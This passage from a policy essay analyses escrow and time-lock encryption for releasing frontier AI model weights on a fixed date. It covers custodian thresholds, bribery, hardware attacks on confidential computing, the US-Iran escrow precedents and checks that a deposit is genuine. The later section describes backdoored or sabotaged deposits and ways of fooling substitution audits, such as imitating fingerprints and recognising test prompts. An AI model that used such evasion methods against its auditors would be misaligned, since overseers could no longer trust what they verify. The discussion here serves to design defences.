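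The scheme's security depends on how many holders each side controls. A release needs *m* of the *n* holders, so the sharer's side can block it by controlling more than *n* − *m*, which leaves too few to rebuild the key. The recipient's side can open the model early if it controls *m*. With nine holders and a threshold of five, the sharer needs five to block and the recipient needs five to open early. The table shows how these numbers change with the threshold when there are nine holders.

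| Holders needed for release | Sharer can block with | Recipient can open early with | Holders who can drop out without stopping the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

The two middle columns always add up to ten, or *n* + 1 in general, so raising the threshold by one means early opening takes one more holder and blocking takes one fewer. Only adding holders can make both harder. Early opening is permanent, while a blocked release can still go ahead later if the shares survive, which favors a high threshold. But the device is meant to restrain the sharer, which favors a low one. With a threshold of five out of nine, early opening and blocking each take five holders.

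Lost shares make it easier for the sharer to block the release. If release requires five of nine shares and two have been lost by the due date, the sharer needs to win over only three of the remaining holders. Shares could easily be lost over a year as staff leave and institutions close, so the holders should prove to each other from time to time that their shares still work. They should also do this at the start, because a dishonest sharer could hand out shares that do not produce the right key.

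Who appoints the holders matters as much as how many there are. Suppose the sharer names three of the nine holders, the recipient names three, and the other three are neutral. If each side's appointees follow its instructions, the three neutral holders decide the outcome, and either side needs two of them to prevail. Assume, for illustration, that each neutral holder has a 10 percent chance of yielding to the sharer, independently of the others. The sharer then has a 2.8 percent chance of being able to block the release. If all nine holders were neutral, with the same 10 percent chance of yielding, the sharer's chance would be about 0.09 percent, or one in 1,100.

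Those odds depend heavily on the holders being independent. If five of them are in one country, a single law or court order could bind all five, so a 10 percent chance of such an order means a 10 percent chance that the release is blocked. An agreement should therefore specify how many jurisdictions the holders must span, rather than how many institutions must take part.

Each model also needs its own key so that the holders can release January's model without exposing December's. With twelve models outstanding, nine holders would have 108 shares between them, which is a trivial amount of data. Five corrupt holders could still open all twelve models unless the agreement uses different groups of holders for different months.

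### What it would take to corrupt a custodian

A store holding a full year of frontier models would attract rival states and criminals outside the agreement as much as it would the recipient. Escrow also gives thieves a second place to steal files that the sharer already guards, and the custodian may have a much smaller security budget. A sharer could therefore sincerely object to escrow on security grounds. Keeping the ciphertext apart from the key answers much of this objection, because a thief would need both the file and *m* shares of the key.

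Either side could bribe the custodian, and the sharer can probably afford to pay more. In the invented case from the previous section, the company releases its model because openly reneging would earn it $300 million and cost it $390 million. If the company instead paid the custodian to lose the file, and everyone believed the loss was an accident, it would keep its collateral and its relationship with the recipient. Any bribe below $300 million would then be worth paying, and few escrow firms could earn that much honestly.

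A weak custodian can be worse than a bare promise, because losing the weights gives the sharer an innocent explanation for not releasing them. The remedy is to require the sharer to replace any deposit that goes missing. The sharer still has its own copy, and the published hash would show whether the replacement was the same file. An accident would then delay the release by only a few days.

Splitting the key among five holders makes bribery more expensive and riskier. The sharer would have to divide its $300 million among them, at most $60 million each, and all five would have to keep quiet. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all five would is only 59 percent.

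Legal pressure and seizure are harder to resist, because a custodian usually has to obey the government of the country it is in. Even a company sharing the weights could persuade that government to forbid the transfer. The custodian should therefore be outside the sharer's territory and have no important business there that the sharer's government could threaten. It should also be outside the recipient's territory, so that the recipient can't seize the weights early.

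Distance protects a custodian from courts and police, but not from an army or from hackers working for a state with much better AI than everyone else. The best protection against such an attacker is probably many holders in many places, because the sharer would have to silence five of nine holders before any could react.

### Custody by secure hardware

Some computer chips can hide data from the people who operate them, a technology called confidential computing, which might reduce the need to trust the custodian. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how it works for AI. The processor creates a sealed environment by encrypting its memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running, so that others can check the machine remotely before trusting it. Nvidia's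 AI chips extend the sealed environment to the model itself and release their session keys only after the attestation has passed.

An escrow could use confidential computing to store each holder's share in a machine whose approved program releases it only on the due date. The holder could not read the share early, so the recipient would have no reason to bribe the holder. This application is an extrapolation, because the technology is usually used to protect customers' data from cloud providers.

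The protection is weak against someone with physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand parts to build a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. It cost less than $1,000, while an earlier estimate for such equipment was $170,000. From the traffic they extracted an Intel machine's attestation key while Intel's system still rated the machine as fully trusted. With that key they could sign attestations for unprotected software. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They report that Intel has indicated it cannot fix this on current processors with an update.

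*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from $159 worth of parts, not counting labour and research, that drops some of the data on its way to memory, so that the processor reads old data as if it were new. On Intel machines, the researchers used it to forge the attestation of a program they controlled. Installing the device takes minutes, after which the attack runs entirely in software. A custodian of weights would have to worry about everyone the researchers expect to have the necessary access, including data-centre staff, anyone who handles the machine in transit, and governments that compel the operator to let them in.

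Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. It lets a malicious operator read and change the protected memory of AMD servers and forge attestations, and the researchers report that it works every time. *Mior* (September 2026) attacks the same component of AMD's processors in a different way and can also forge attestations. Both attacks can be carried out by the machine's operator, which in an escrow would be the custodian the hardware was supposed to guard against.

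Another gap in attestation is that it proves what software is running but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker can divert a connection from an approved machine to a compromised one without the user noticing. His team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. In an escrow, a holder could check an approved machine but send its share to a compromised one.

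Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some operators are now introducing. One is to verify a machine's location, and the other is to accept only individual processors known to be in secure buildings. Both would help, but they make the escrow depend again on whoever runs the building.

Most of these attacks would help a recipient or a thief open the weights early. A sharer that wants to block a release has a simpler option, because whoever controls the machine can switch it off. The hardware can protect the key's secrecy but cannot guarantee its delivery. A dishonest sharer might also use forged attestations to convince the recipient that a machine holds the key and will release it, when neither is true.

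A foreign recipient would have another reason for doubt, because confidential computing depends on trusting the manufacturer, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. China, for instance, would have to believe that the US government could not make these companies sign a false attestation to help an American sharer. Secure hardware therefore looks useful as extra protection for each holder's share, in an escrow that would still work if that protection failed.

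### Iran's money in 1981 and 2023

States have used escrow when neither trusted the other to go first. Two cases involving the United States and Iran ended very differently, and much of the difference came from who still had a veto after the transfer.

In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the United States froze Iran's assets. By January 1981, the two governments had agreed to exchange the assets for 52 American hostages. Under the Algiers Accords, Algeria acted as the go-between. The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) sets out the mechanism:

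- The United States moved the assets to a central bank that both sides accepted, the Bank of England, which held them in an account in the name of Algeria's central bank.
- When Algeria certified that the 52 hostages had safely left Iran, its central bank had to tell the Bank of England to transfer the assets immediately.
- Until then, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gave notice and the hostages left within those 72 hours, the transfer still went ahead. If they did not, or if Iran withdrew, the assets went back to the United States.

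The assets came to more than $7.955 billion in cash, gold and securities, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), a court that the Accords created. Beforehand, President Jimmy Carter (1981) cleared the legal obstacles at home with *Executive Order 12276*, which allowed the Treasury to compel the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to take part, shielded anyone who followed the order in good faith from liability, and directed the Attorney General to defend the arrangement in court.

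The exchange worked. The hostages left, Algeria certified their departure, and the Bank of England carried out its instructions. By then the assets were outside American jurisdiction, so the United States could no longer change its mind and freeze them. The trigger for releasing the assets was also a plain fact that a neutral government could observe, and each side got what it wanted at almost the same time.

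The dispute over the leftover money is a useful comparison. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986), the Bank of England sent $3.667 billion back to the New York Fed to repay bank loans to Iran. Repaying the loans took less than that, and in 1982 Iran filed a claim for the rest. The United States replied that the tribunal had no power to decide the matter and that the two governments should negotiate. By March 1986 the account had grown to $485 million. That year the tribunal ruled that the United States could not keep money it had not used for the agreed purposes. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Return $454 Million in Iran Funds* reports that Washington finally agreed to hand over $454 million and keep $66 million for outstanding claims. Iran's official news agency said in May 1987 that the money had arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times'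 *The World* (1987).

The assets in London moved as soon as the hostages were free, while the surplus in New York took more than six years. Location may not fully explain the delay, because the Accords were also much less clear about the surplus than about the main transfer. A sharer of model weights should therefore keep the deposit out of their own reach and write down what happens to every part of it.

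The Accords also created long-running collateral. Half of some later transfers went into a Security Account, up to $1 billion, to pay American claims against Iran. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up, and it would get the remainder only when the tribunal's president certified that all awards against it had been paid. This is one answer to Patell and Guest's question about when to return collateral. A sharer could likewise get its deposit back only after the last model it owed had arrived, although its duty to top up the account would be just another promise. A treaty printed in Tractatenblad (1981), the Dutch government's treaty series, protected the account by giving the banks that ran it immunity from jurisdiction in the countries that signed. Custodians of escrowed weights would want the same protection.

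Other parts of the 1981 design would be dangerous to copy. Its default was to return the assets to the United States, and either side could withdraw at short notice. This was tolerable because Iran would still have had the hostages if the United States had pulled out. A recipient of weights, however, may have kept its side of the bargain months earlier, for example by stopping its own research, and could not get that time back. A sharer's notice of withdrawal should therefore not affect models it has already deposited. The 1981 custodian also had to resist pressure only briefly before the main transfer, while a custodian of weights would face it all year round.

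The 2023 exchange looked similar. The Oman Observer's *Iran releases 5 Americans* reports that Iran freed five Americans, and that the United States told Iran about $6 billion of its oil revenue had moved from South Korea to a bank account in Qatar. Iran's president said the purpose was humanitarian. After Hamas attacked Israel the following month, when the prisoners were already home, the United States and Qatar reportedly agreed to deny Iran access to the money for the time being.

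Iran's money was still subject to American influence after it left South Korea, because Qatar hosts a large American air base and a bank that defies US sanctions risks losing access to the dollar. The United States had meant to keep control over how Iran spent the money, so for Washington the arrangement worked as intended. It failed for Iran because only the first of the two stages of release was automatic. The money reached the account, but every payment out of it still depended on American consent.

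The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal described this distinction in 1986. It held that Iran's financial position would be restored only when Iran had recovered the "free disposition" of its assets, and that assets still in escrow did not count. By that standard, a recipient that holds a year of ciphertext has received nothing until it also has the keys. Even with the keys, it has less than it was promised if it needs the sharer's permission to run the model, such as an export licence for the necessary chips.

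A new agreement between the United States and Iran, as published in KQ2's *US releases official agreement with Iran* (2026), is meant to close this gap. The United States promises to make Iran's frozen funds fully usable for payments to anyone Iran's central bank chooses, whether or not the money moves to another account, and to issue all the licences this requires. But the agreement leaves the release procedures to later negotiations, so Iran would still need American cooperation before it could spend anything. An escrow for weights would have the same weakness if it set delivery for 1 January 2028 but left the sharer to negotiate the delivery procedure in December.

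## Can encryption release the weights on a fixed date?

A custodian has to release the weights on the due date, so a sharer that wants to withhold them can try to stop the custodian. Time-lock encryption is meant to make the custodian's action unnecessary. The recipient gets the encrypted weights on the day the sharer first uses the model and can decrypt them a year later, even if the sharer no longer wants to release them. Nobody appears to have tried this with model weights.

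### Locking only the key

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. The sharer doesn't have to time-lock all of it:

1. It picks a random 32-byte key and encrypts the weights with it in the ordinary way.
2. It sends the ciphertext to the recipient, which takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. The recipient can then make as many copies as it likes.
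3. It time-locks the 32-byte key and sends that as well.

Cryptographers call this hybrid encryption. The file is 62.5 billion times the size of the key, but the lock only has to hold the 32-byte key, so it works for a model of any size. Guessing the key is infeasible because there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. In the running example, once a year's worth of models is awaiting release, the recipient would hold 24 terabytes of ciphertext and lack only 384 bytes of keys.

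*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes two ways to delay access to a decryption key, and most later methods use one of them. In the first, recovering the key requires a calculation that takes a known amount of time. The second relies on trusted parties to publish a secret on a set date.

### A calculation that takes a year

Rivest and colleagues chose repeated squaring for their puzzle because they wanted a calculation that neither extra computers nor luck could shorten. The simplest puzzle would be a weak key that one computer needs about a year to guess, but a thousand computers could divide the guesses and finish in under nine hours, and someone could guess right on the first day.

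The sharer picks two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product, *n*. The recipient starts with a given number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long, but suppose *p* is 11 and *q* is 23, so *n* is 253. Starting from 2, eight squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36 and 31. The third number is 3 because 16 × 16 is 256, which is 3 more than 253. If the key is 5, the sharer publishes 5 + 31 = 36. The recipient does all eight squarings to reach 31, then subtracts it from 36 to get the key.

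The sharer needs a shortcut, because otherwise it would take a year to make each puzzle. Eight squarings raise 2 to the power 2⁸, or 256. Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can divide 256 by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which is 220, and use the remainder, 36, as the power instead. 2 to the power 36 also leaves 31 when divided by *n*. The shortcut saves little work in a puzzle of eight steps, but in one of trillions of steps, where *n* has about 600 digits, the sharer still needs only a few thousand multiplications.

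To use the shortcut, the recipient would have to work out *p* and *q* from *n*, which Rivest and colleagues judged to be far slower than doing the squarings if the primes are large. Extra computers help little, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before and only a little parallel work is possible within a single squaring.

The number of squarings, *t*, sets the length of the lock:

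*t* = *S* × *T*

The lock requires *t* = *S* × *T* squarings, where *S* is the number of squarings the solver can do per second and *T* is the number of seconds the lock should last. For a solver that does a million squarings per second, a twelve-month lock needs about 31.5 trillion squarings. A solver twice as fast opens the same lock in six months, and one ten times as fast opens it in about five weeks. The sharer can set *t* exactly but has to guess *S*.

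### A 35-year lock that lasted 20 years

Ronald Rivest tested his own method over two decades. In 1999, when the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sealed a time capsule for its 35th anniversary, he wrote LCS35, a puzzle meant to take 35 years to solve. The Register (2019) reports that the puzzle requires 79,685,186,856,218 squarings, with an *n* of 616 digits.

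Rivest explains in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* how he arrived at a number of that size. He estimated that a Java program on a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings per second. He assumed that speeds would rise by 22 percent a year until 2012, a thirteenfold gain, and by 7.5 percent a year from then until 2034, a further fivefold gain. A solver in 2034 would then do about 195,000 squarings per second.

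Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019. He used one core of an ordinary desktop processor and replaced the Java program with a faster free library for large-number arithmetic. According to Wired's *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*, his computer ran day and night except during holidays and power cuts. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) gives Fabrot's time as three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* rounds it to three and a half years. By the shorter figure, he averaged about 780,000 squarings per second, four times the speed Rivest had expected for 2034.

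A group called Cryptophage finished on 10 May 2019 after only two months, using a new squaring algorithm on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a single task. *Time-lock encryption*, an online survey of these methods, says that a chip built only for this purpose might have needed about six days.

The last column below shows how long each solver would take to open a lock that the sharer set to last twelve months on Fabrot's desktop.

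| Solver | Time for LCS35 | Squarings per second | Time to open the twelve-month lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrot's desktop | 39 months | about 780,000 | 12 months |
| Cryptophage's FPGA | 2 months | about 15 million | 19 days |
| Purpose-built chip (projected) | 6 days | about 150 million | 2 days |

In twenty years, nobody found a way to avoid the squarings. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that the challenge of doing roughly 80 trillion of them remained unbroken, but that computers had become able to do each one much faster than he had predicted.

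That is a serious weakness for locking up valuable weights, because the recipient could be a state that can afford to design its own chip. The sharer could set the puzzle for the fastest chip it can imagine, but if it guessed too high, the recipient would have to wait longer than agreed. A puzzle meant to take the projected chip twelve months would take Fabrot's desktop almost two centuries. A sharer acting in bad faith could claim to fear secret hardware and set a puzzle that nobody could finish in time. An agreement would therefore have to fix *t* in advance, and the recipient would need access to hardware as fast as the agreement assumed.

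One proposed remedy is to measure how fast the puzzles can be solved instead of guessing. *Time-lock encryption* credits the idea to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Prize money would be locked behind several public puzzles, and the time people took to claim it would show how fast they can solve them. The survey points out that a state might not reveal its best machine for a cash prize. A state that expected early access to frontier models would have even more reason to hide it.

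A one-year puzzle also opens after a year of continuous computing rather than on a fixed date, so a recipient that starts three months late finishes three months late. Rivest and colleagues thought their method might be best suited to locks of under a month. A single arithmetic error could ruin all the computation after it, although co-author Adi Shamir devised a quick test that lets the solver check its work along the way.

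With monthly releases, the recipient would have to solve twelve puzzles at once. Newcastle University's *Protect now, reveal later* (2025) describes a way to join puzzles into a chain, where each puzzle starts from the answer to the one before. In its example, two messages are locked for 24 and 40 hours. Solving the puzzles separately takes 64 hours of computing, but solving them as a chain takes 40, because the second adds only 16 hours. By the same reasoning, one machine could open the whole monthly schedule, with each new model adding about a month of work. However, a recipient with a faster machine than expected would get further ahead of schedule with every model.

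### A network that publishes the key on the date

The other approach ties decryption to a clock. drand is software that lets a group of computers jointly publish a new random number at regular intervals. The League of Entropy, whose members include companies, universities and foundations, runs the main public network. drand's newer network, quicknet, publishes a new value every three seconds (Romailler, 2023, *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*). Each value is a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check.

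The network signs nothing but a counter, called the round number. Everyone can work out when the network will reach a given round, but nobody can work out the signature in advance without the network's secret key. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, in *tlock*, use the future signature as the key to a lock. For the January model in the running example, the process has four steps:

1. **Setup.** The League's computers, called nodes, generate a secret number *s* together. Each node gets only a share of it, and no machine ever holds the whole. The network publishes a matching public key.
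2. **Encryption.** The sharer works out which round falls on 1 January 2028, which is roughly number 45.8 million on quicknet. It combines that number with the public key and a random number of its own to lock the 32-byte key. It doesn't need to contact the network.
3. **Signature.** When the date arrives, each node signs the round number with its share and broadcasts the result. Any group of nodes that reaches the threshold can combine these pieces into the full signature without ever rebuilding *s*.
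4. **Decryption.** The recipient downloads the signature, unlocks the 32-byte key and decrypts the weights.

This works because the sharer and the recipient can calculate the same number from different information. Both use a *pairing*, a function *e* that turns two points on special curves into a number. Multiplying either point by a number raises the result to that power, so *e*(*aX*, *bY*) = *e*(*X*, *Y*)^(*ab*). Let *G* be a fixed public point and *H* a point calculated from the round number. The network's public key is *sG*, and the signature it publishes on the release date is *sH*.

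The sharer picks a random number *r*, sends the recipient *rG*, and scrambles the key using *e*(*sG*, *H*)^*r*. On the due date, the network publishes *sH*, and the recipient can get the same value by calculating *e*(*rG*, *sH*), since both equal *e*(*G*, *H*)^(*rs*). Until then, the recipient has no practical way to get it. This works without the sharer learning *s* or the recipient learning *r*.

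The lock opens within seconds of the set time, and the recipient doesn't have to spend a year computing. Anyone with the ciphertext can decrypt it after that, which suits a release to the public. If the recipient is a single state, the sharer can first encrypt the file so that only that state can read it, and then apply the time lock.

This leaves the key-holders with much less to decide than an escrow would. In January 2028, the nodes sign the next number as usual, and nobody at the League has to consider the sharer's model or even know it exists. To block the release, the sharer would have to stop the network from signing that number for everybody. Other users would notice, including Filecoin, a data-storage blockchain that depends on drand to keep producing blocks. The sharer could also lock copies of the key to several later rounds, so one missed signature would only delay the release.

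### Who runs the network, and could they open it early?

Gailly and colleagues reported a threshold of 13 out of 23 nodes. By October 2023, Romailler gave it as 12 out of 22 and expected the threshold to rise as more members joined. The Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya joined in July 2025, according to drand's developer, Randamu (2025), but older members have left. The network had 15 independent organisations in mid-2026, according to drand's *Join us as a partner!*.

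The threshold may have changed since 2023, because the League regularly gives its nodes new shares of the same secret. *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*, a page on the grant-tracking site Karma, lists one such ceremony for every quarter of 2026. A sharer should check the current threshold before each deposit.

If enough nodes collude, they can rebuild *s* and calculate every future signature at once. In the running example, that would open all twelve outstanding models, and people outside the group might not notice. Some members run more than one node, so fewer organisations would have to collude than the threshold suggests. drand's *Timelock Encryption* says quicknet started with 18 organisations running 22 nodes. With a threshold of 12, as few as eight organisations could have been enough.

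A sharer that wanted to block a release would have needed 11 of the 22 nodes to send nothing. In the hypothetical case where withholding a model is worth $300 million, the sharer could offer each node's operator up to $27 million. League members run their nodes for free, and in 2026 Filecoin granted $31,000 towards drand's servers and quarterly ceremonies. That funding may be enough for a public source of random numbers, but it is very little for a network that protects frontier models from states.

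Paying the key-holders and requiring deposits from them might help. In *Send Message to the Future*, Li, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024) describe a system in which a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, pays holders for revealing their shares on time. They tested a prototype with more than 1,000 transactions. Their design also lets anyone check that a revealed share is correct. In some earlier systems, a dishonest user could publish false check values and make honest holders lose their deposits.

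*Time-lock encryption* objects that deposits can't deter holders from secretly opening the weights early, because no one can prove that they did. One company could also pose as many separate holders. These objections are serious for a sharer worried about leaks, but matter less to a recipient worried about reneging, because everyone can see when a holder fails to publish on the due date. The deposits would still have to exceed whatever the sharer could pay holders not to publish.

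It might be more practical to run a separate network for the weights, using drand's open-source software and nodes that the sharer and recipient choose together. They would again have to appoint holders, as in any escrow, but the holders would only have to keep the network running on schedule, without handling each model separately.

### What happens if the network shuts down?

A shutdown could be worse for the recipient than early opening, because they might never be able to decrypt the model. drand's documentation says that the League's members would delete their keys if it closed. It mentions only files encrypted after the closure, but a file encrypted before the closure for release after it would also stay locked, since no one could produce the signature needed to decrypt it.

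This is a realistic worry, because the League has already retired a network that supported time locks. It launched fastnet in March 2023 and soon found that fastnet's signatures didn't follow the technical standard. It launched quicknet as a replacement that August, and drand told fastnet's users to move by 31 October 2024. Suppose a sharer had locked a model to fastnet in December 2023 for release in December 2024. Because the release date fell after the deadline, someone with the unencrypted key would have had to lock it again on quicknet. Only the sharer had that key, so an ordinary software upgrade would have given it a new chance to renege by doing nothing.

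The League's governance has changed too. In May 2025, Randamu (2025) announced a new Swiss non-profit to govern it, and the Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography* now describes that non-profit as the League's steward. None of this suggests that quicknet is about to close, and Romailler reported that the same nodes had run an older network for three years without missing a signature. But a sharer with a twelve-month lag needs quicknet to keep running for a year after each deposit.

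Part of the solution is to commit the operators in advance to passing the secret on to their successors instead of deleting it. The sharer could also split the key among three independent networks so that any two could release it. If each network had a 5 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of a failed release would drop to 0.7 percent. A backup puzzle that takes perhaps two years to solve would let the recipient open the model eventually even if the networks failed. The puzzle would have to be slow enough that a fast chip couldn't solve it before the release date.

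### Quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer would defeat both kinds of lock. For a squaring puzzle, it could use Shor's algorithm to find *p* and *q*, then take the sharer's shortcut. It could also break the mathematics behind drand's signatures and open every file locked to the network, including those whose dates had not arrived. Either failure would release the weights early, which would harm the sharer rather than the recipient.

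The danger depends heavily on how long the lock has to last. drand's documentation uses the example of a file encrypted for 1,000 years, but the sharer's lock only has to last twelve months. If a quantum computer able to break the lock looked close, the sharer could switch methods for new deposits, and all the old ones would open on schedule within a year.

For puzzles, a possible replacement is a chain of hashes, in which the solver fingerprints a number, then fingerprints the result, and so on. This doesn't depend on *p* and *q*, so Shor's algorithm provides no shortcut. The sharer has no shortcut either, and has to do as much work as the solver, but it can prepare separate stretches of the chain on many machines at the same time and link them afterwards. *Time-lock encryption* estimates that a thousand processors could prepare a three-year lock in a day. It also warns against using such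 chains for anything real until a cryptographer has proved them secure.

Replacing drand's method is harder, because it depends on an unusual form of encryption in which a date can serve as a public key. Gailly and colleagues list a quantum-resistant version as future work. One version of the older 1996 scheme might avoid the problem. Each trusted party creates a pair of keys for every future date, publishes the encryption keys immediately, and publishes each matching decryption key when its date arrives. This requires only ordinary public-key encryption, for which quantum-resistant methods already exist. Covering every few seconds would take an unwieldy number of keys, but a monthly release would need just twelve pairs a year from each party.

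### Using a blockchain as the clock

Witness encryption could in principle avoid both the inaccurate timing of a puzzle and a network's need for key-holders. It locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a stated mathematical problem can open it, even if nobody knew the solution when the sharer locked the message.

*How to build time-lock encryption* (Liu, Jager and colleagues, 2015) uses this to make Bitcoin serve as a clock. Bitcoin's computers compete to add a block of transactions to a shared chain about every ten minutes, and each block takes an enormous amount of computing. A sharer could lock its key so that unlocking it requires a valid chain about 52,600 blocks longer than today's, which would take roughly a year to appear. Everyone could then open the model at the same time, without doing any special computing or relying on a key-holder. To open it early, the recipient would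 have to produce blocks faster than the whole Bitcoin network.

Individual blocks arrive irregularly. Li and colleagues found that from July 2022 to July 2023 a block was more than twice as likely to arrive after one minute as after ten. Over a year the short and long gaps mostly cancel out, so a small error in the average matters more. Blocks arrived every 9.8 minutes on average over that period, and at that rate a one-year lock would open about a week early.

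The main obstacle is that witness encryption isn't ready to use. The design by Liu and colleagues depends on multilinear maps, mathematical tools that no one had yet built securely, according to Gailly and colleagues. *Time-lock encryption* describes existing implementations as too slow to be practical. Its assessment of program obfuscation is equally pessimistic. In that related approach, the sharer would hide the key inside a program that nobody could take apart and that would reveal the key only after receiving enough new blocks.

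More practical blockchain designs rely on key-holders again. *Time-Lock Encrypted Storage for Blockchains* (Agarwal, Babel and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, proposes storing encrypted values on a blockchain and opening them at a chosen block. It builds on threshold encryption, so the blockchain sets the release time but a group still controls the key. For now, a sharer has to choose between a puzzle, whose opening date is uncertain, and a network that may not last until the release date.

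### What the sharer can no longer do

Once the recipient has copied the ciphertext and a correctly locked key, the sharer can't recall the deposit. Even if the sharer changes its mind, gets a new government or deletes its own copy of the model, the recipient still has everything the sharer needed to provide. If the key is locked with a puzzle, the recipient only has to keep computing. A network also needs enough nodes to keep signing until the due date, and the sharer could still try to stop them. After the signature is public, the sharer can't prevent decryption.

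The guarantee goes no further than that. It doesn't protect the recipient from a junk deposit or a missing one.

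## What stops the sharer from depositing a fake, or nothing?

With a secure time lock, a sharer can renege only on the deposit date. In the running example, a sharer that wants to withhold its January 2027 model has to cheat on the day it deploys the model, by locking up a fake or nothing at all, because it cannot refuse to release the real weights in January 2028 once they are locked. A fake is more tempting because the recipient may not discover it for a year.

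### What a false deposit can contain

A false deposit can take at least four forms:

- **Random data.** This would pass for ciphertext until the due date. Locking the wrong 32-byte key has the same effect and looks more like an honest mistake.
- **A weaker model.** Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways for an AI company to save money by secretly serving customers something cheaper than it advertises, such as an older or smaller model, or the right model with its numbers rounded more coarsely. A sharer could put any of these in a deposit.
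- **A sabotaged model.** The sharer could train the model to do badly at one valuable task, such as chip design. It could also add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.
- **An incomplete package.** A model's replies also depend on its number formats, the layout of its network, the software that splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), any hidden instructions, and the rule for picking each token. Song notes that everything except the weights is small, so a sharer can't blame storage costs for leaving it out.

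No check on the deposit can supply the chips to run it, so the agreement would have to guarantee access to those separately.

### Comparing the deposit with the deployed model

The easiest check is the published hash, but it only commits the sharer to one file. Someone still has to show that the sharer's customers were using that file.

A custodian that can run the deposited model could send the same prompts to it and to the sharer's public service, then compare the replies. Random data would fail immediately. Detecting a weaker model requires statistics, because most services pick words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently.

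Researchers have built such tests for customers who have a genuine copy of an open-weight model and suspect that a service is running something else. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes several, including one that compares many samples of text from the genuine copy and the service. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an audit by Gao and colleagues found that a third of the Llama services they tested deviated from the reference weights. Differences can also arise without fraud. *API-TAIL* cites experiments in which identical weights gave different replies when run on different serving software.

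A dishonest sharer that recognised the custodian's test prompts could answer them with the weak model it had deposited, so that the outputs matched. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns of the reverse case, in which a provider could recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. The custodian should therefore test through ordinary customer accounts, using prompts that look like other customers'.

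The sharer could also train a weak model to imitate the strong one. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) mentions a method called GhostPrint that imitates the response patterns some tests use as fingerprints. Copying these patterns is presumably easier than copying ability, so the custodian's test should include problems that only the deployed model is good enough to solve.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software method available to users reliably catches a provider determined to hide a model substitution. The strongest method compares log probabilities, the scores a model gives to each possible next token, and can detect even coarser rounding of the weights or a minor version change. It requires a reference copy of the model, which a custodian would have in the deposit. The sharer's service would also have to disclose its log probabilities, which the agreement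 could require.

With a time lock, nobody can run the deposit until the due date, so the testing has to happen before encryption. An inspector at the sharer's data centre could do it in four steps:

1. Choose some of the servers that are handling customers' requests, at random, and calculate the hash of the weights they are using.
2. Check that the file for deposit has the same hash.
3. Run the model from the deposit package alone, to make sure nothing is missing.
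4. Watch the sharer encrypt that file and lock its key, then publish the hash of the ciphertext.

This proves that the deposit matches what those servers were running that day. The inspector only needs to take away the hashes, not the weights. The sharer could still prepare a few servers for the visit, so the inspector must be free to choose servers at any site.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss the similar problem of how a country evaluating another's model can know that it is the deployed one. They suggest running the model in a sealed hardware environment that can show its code and weights match those in deployment. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, and the attacks on confidential computing published in 2026 support this doubt. But they argue that physical access can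 often replace technology that isn't ready, which favours sending an inspector.

None of these comparisons would expose a backdoor that is also in the deployed model, because the deposited file would be identical to the deployed one. The sharer would, however, be exposing its own customers to the backdoor and would risk someone else finding the trigger. The recipient could test and retrain the model after delivery but could not be sure that this had removed the backdoor.

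### Proving which model answered

A sharer may refuse to let a foreign inspector near its servers. A zero-knowledge proof could replace part of the inspection, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that a particular set of weights produced a given reply to a given prompt. Applied to the January model, the check would work like this:

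1. On deployment day, the sharer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The inspector sends prompts through ordinary customer accounts and collects the replies.
3. The inspector picks some of those replies at random, and the sharer has to produce a proof for each.
4. Anyone can check a proof using the commitment, the prompt and the reply.
5. When the lock opens a year later, the recipient checks that the weights match the commitment.

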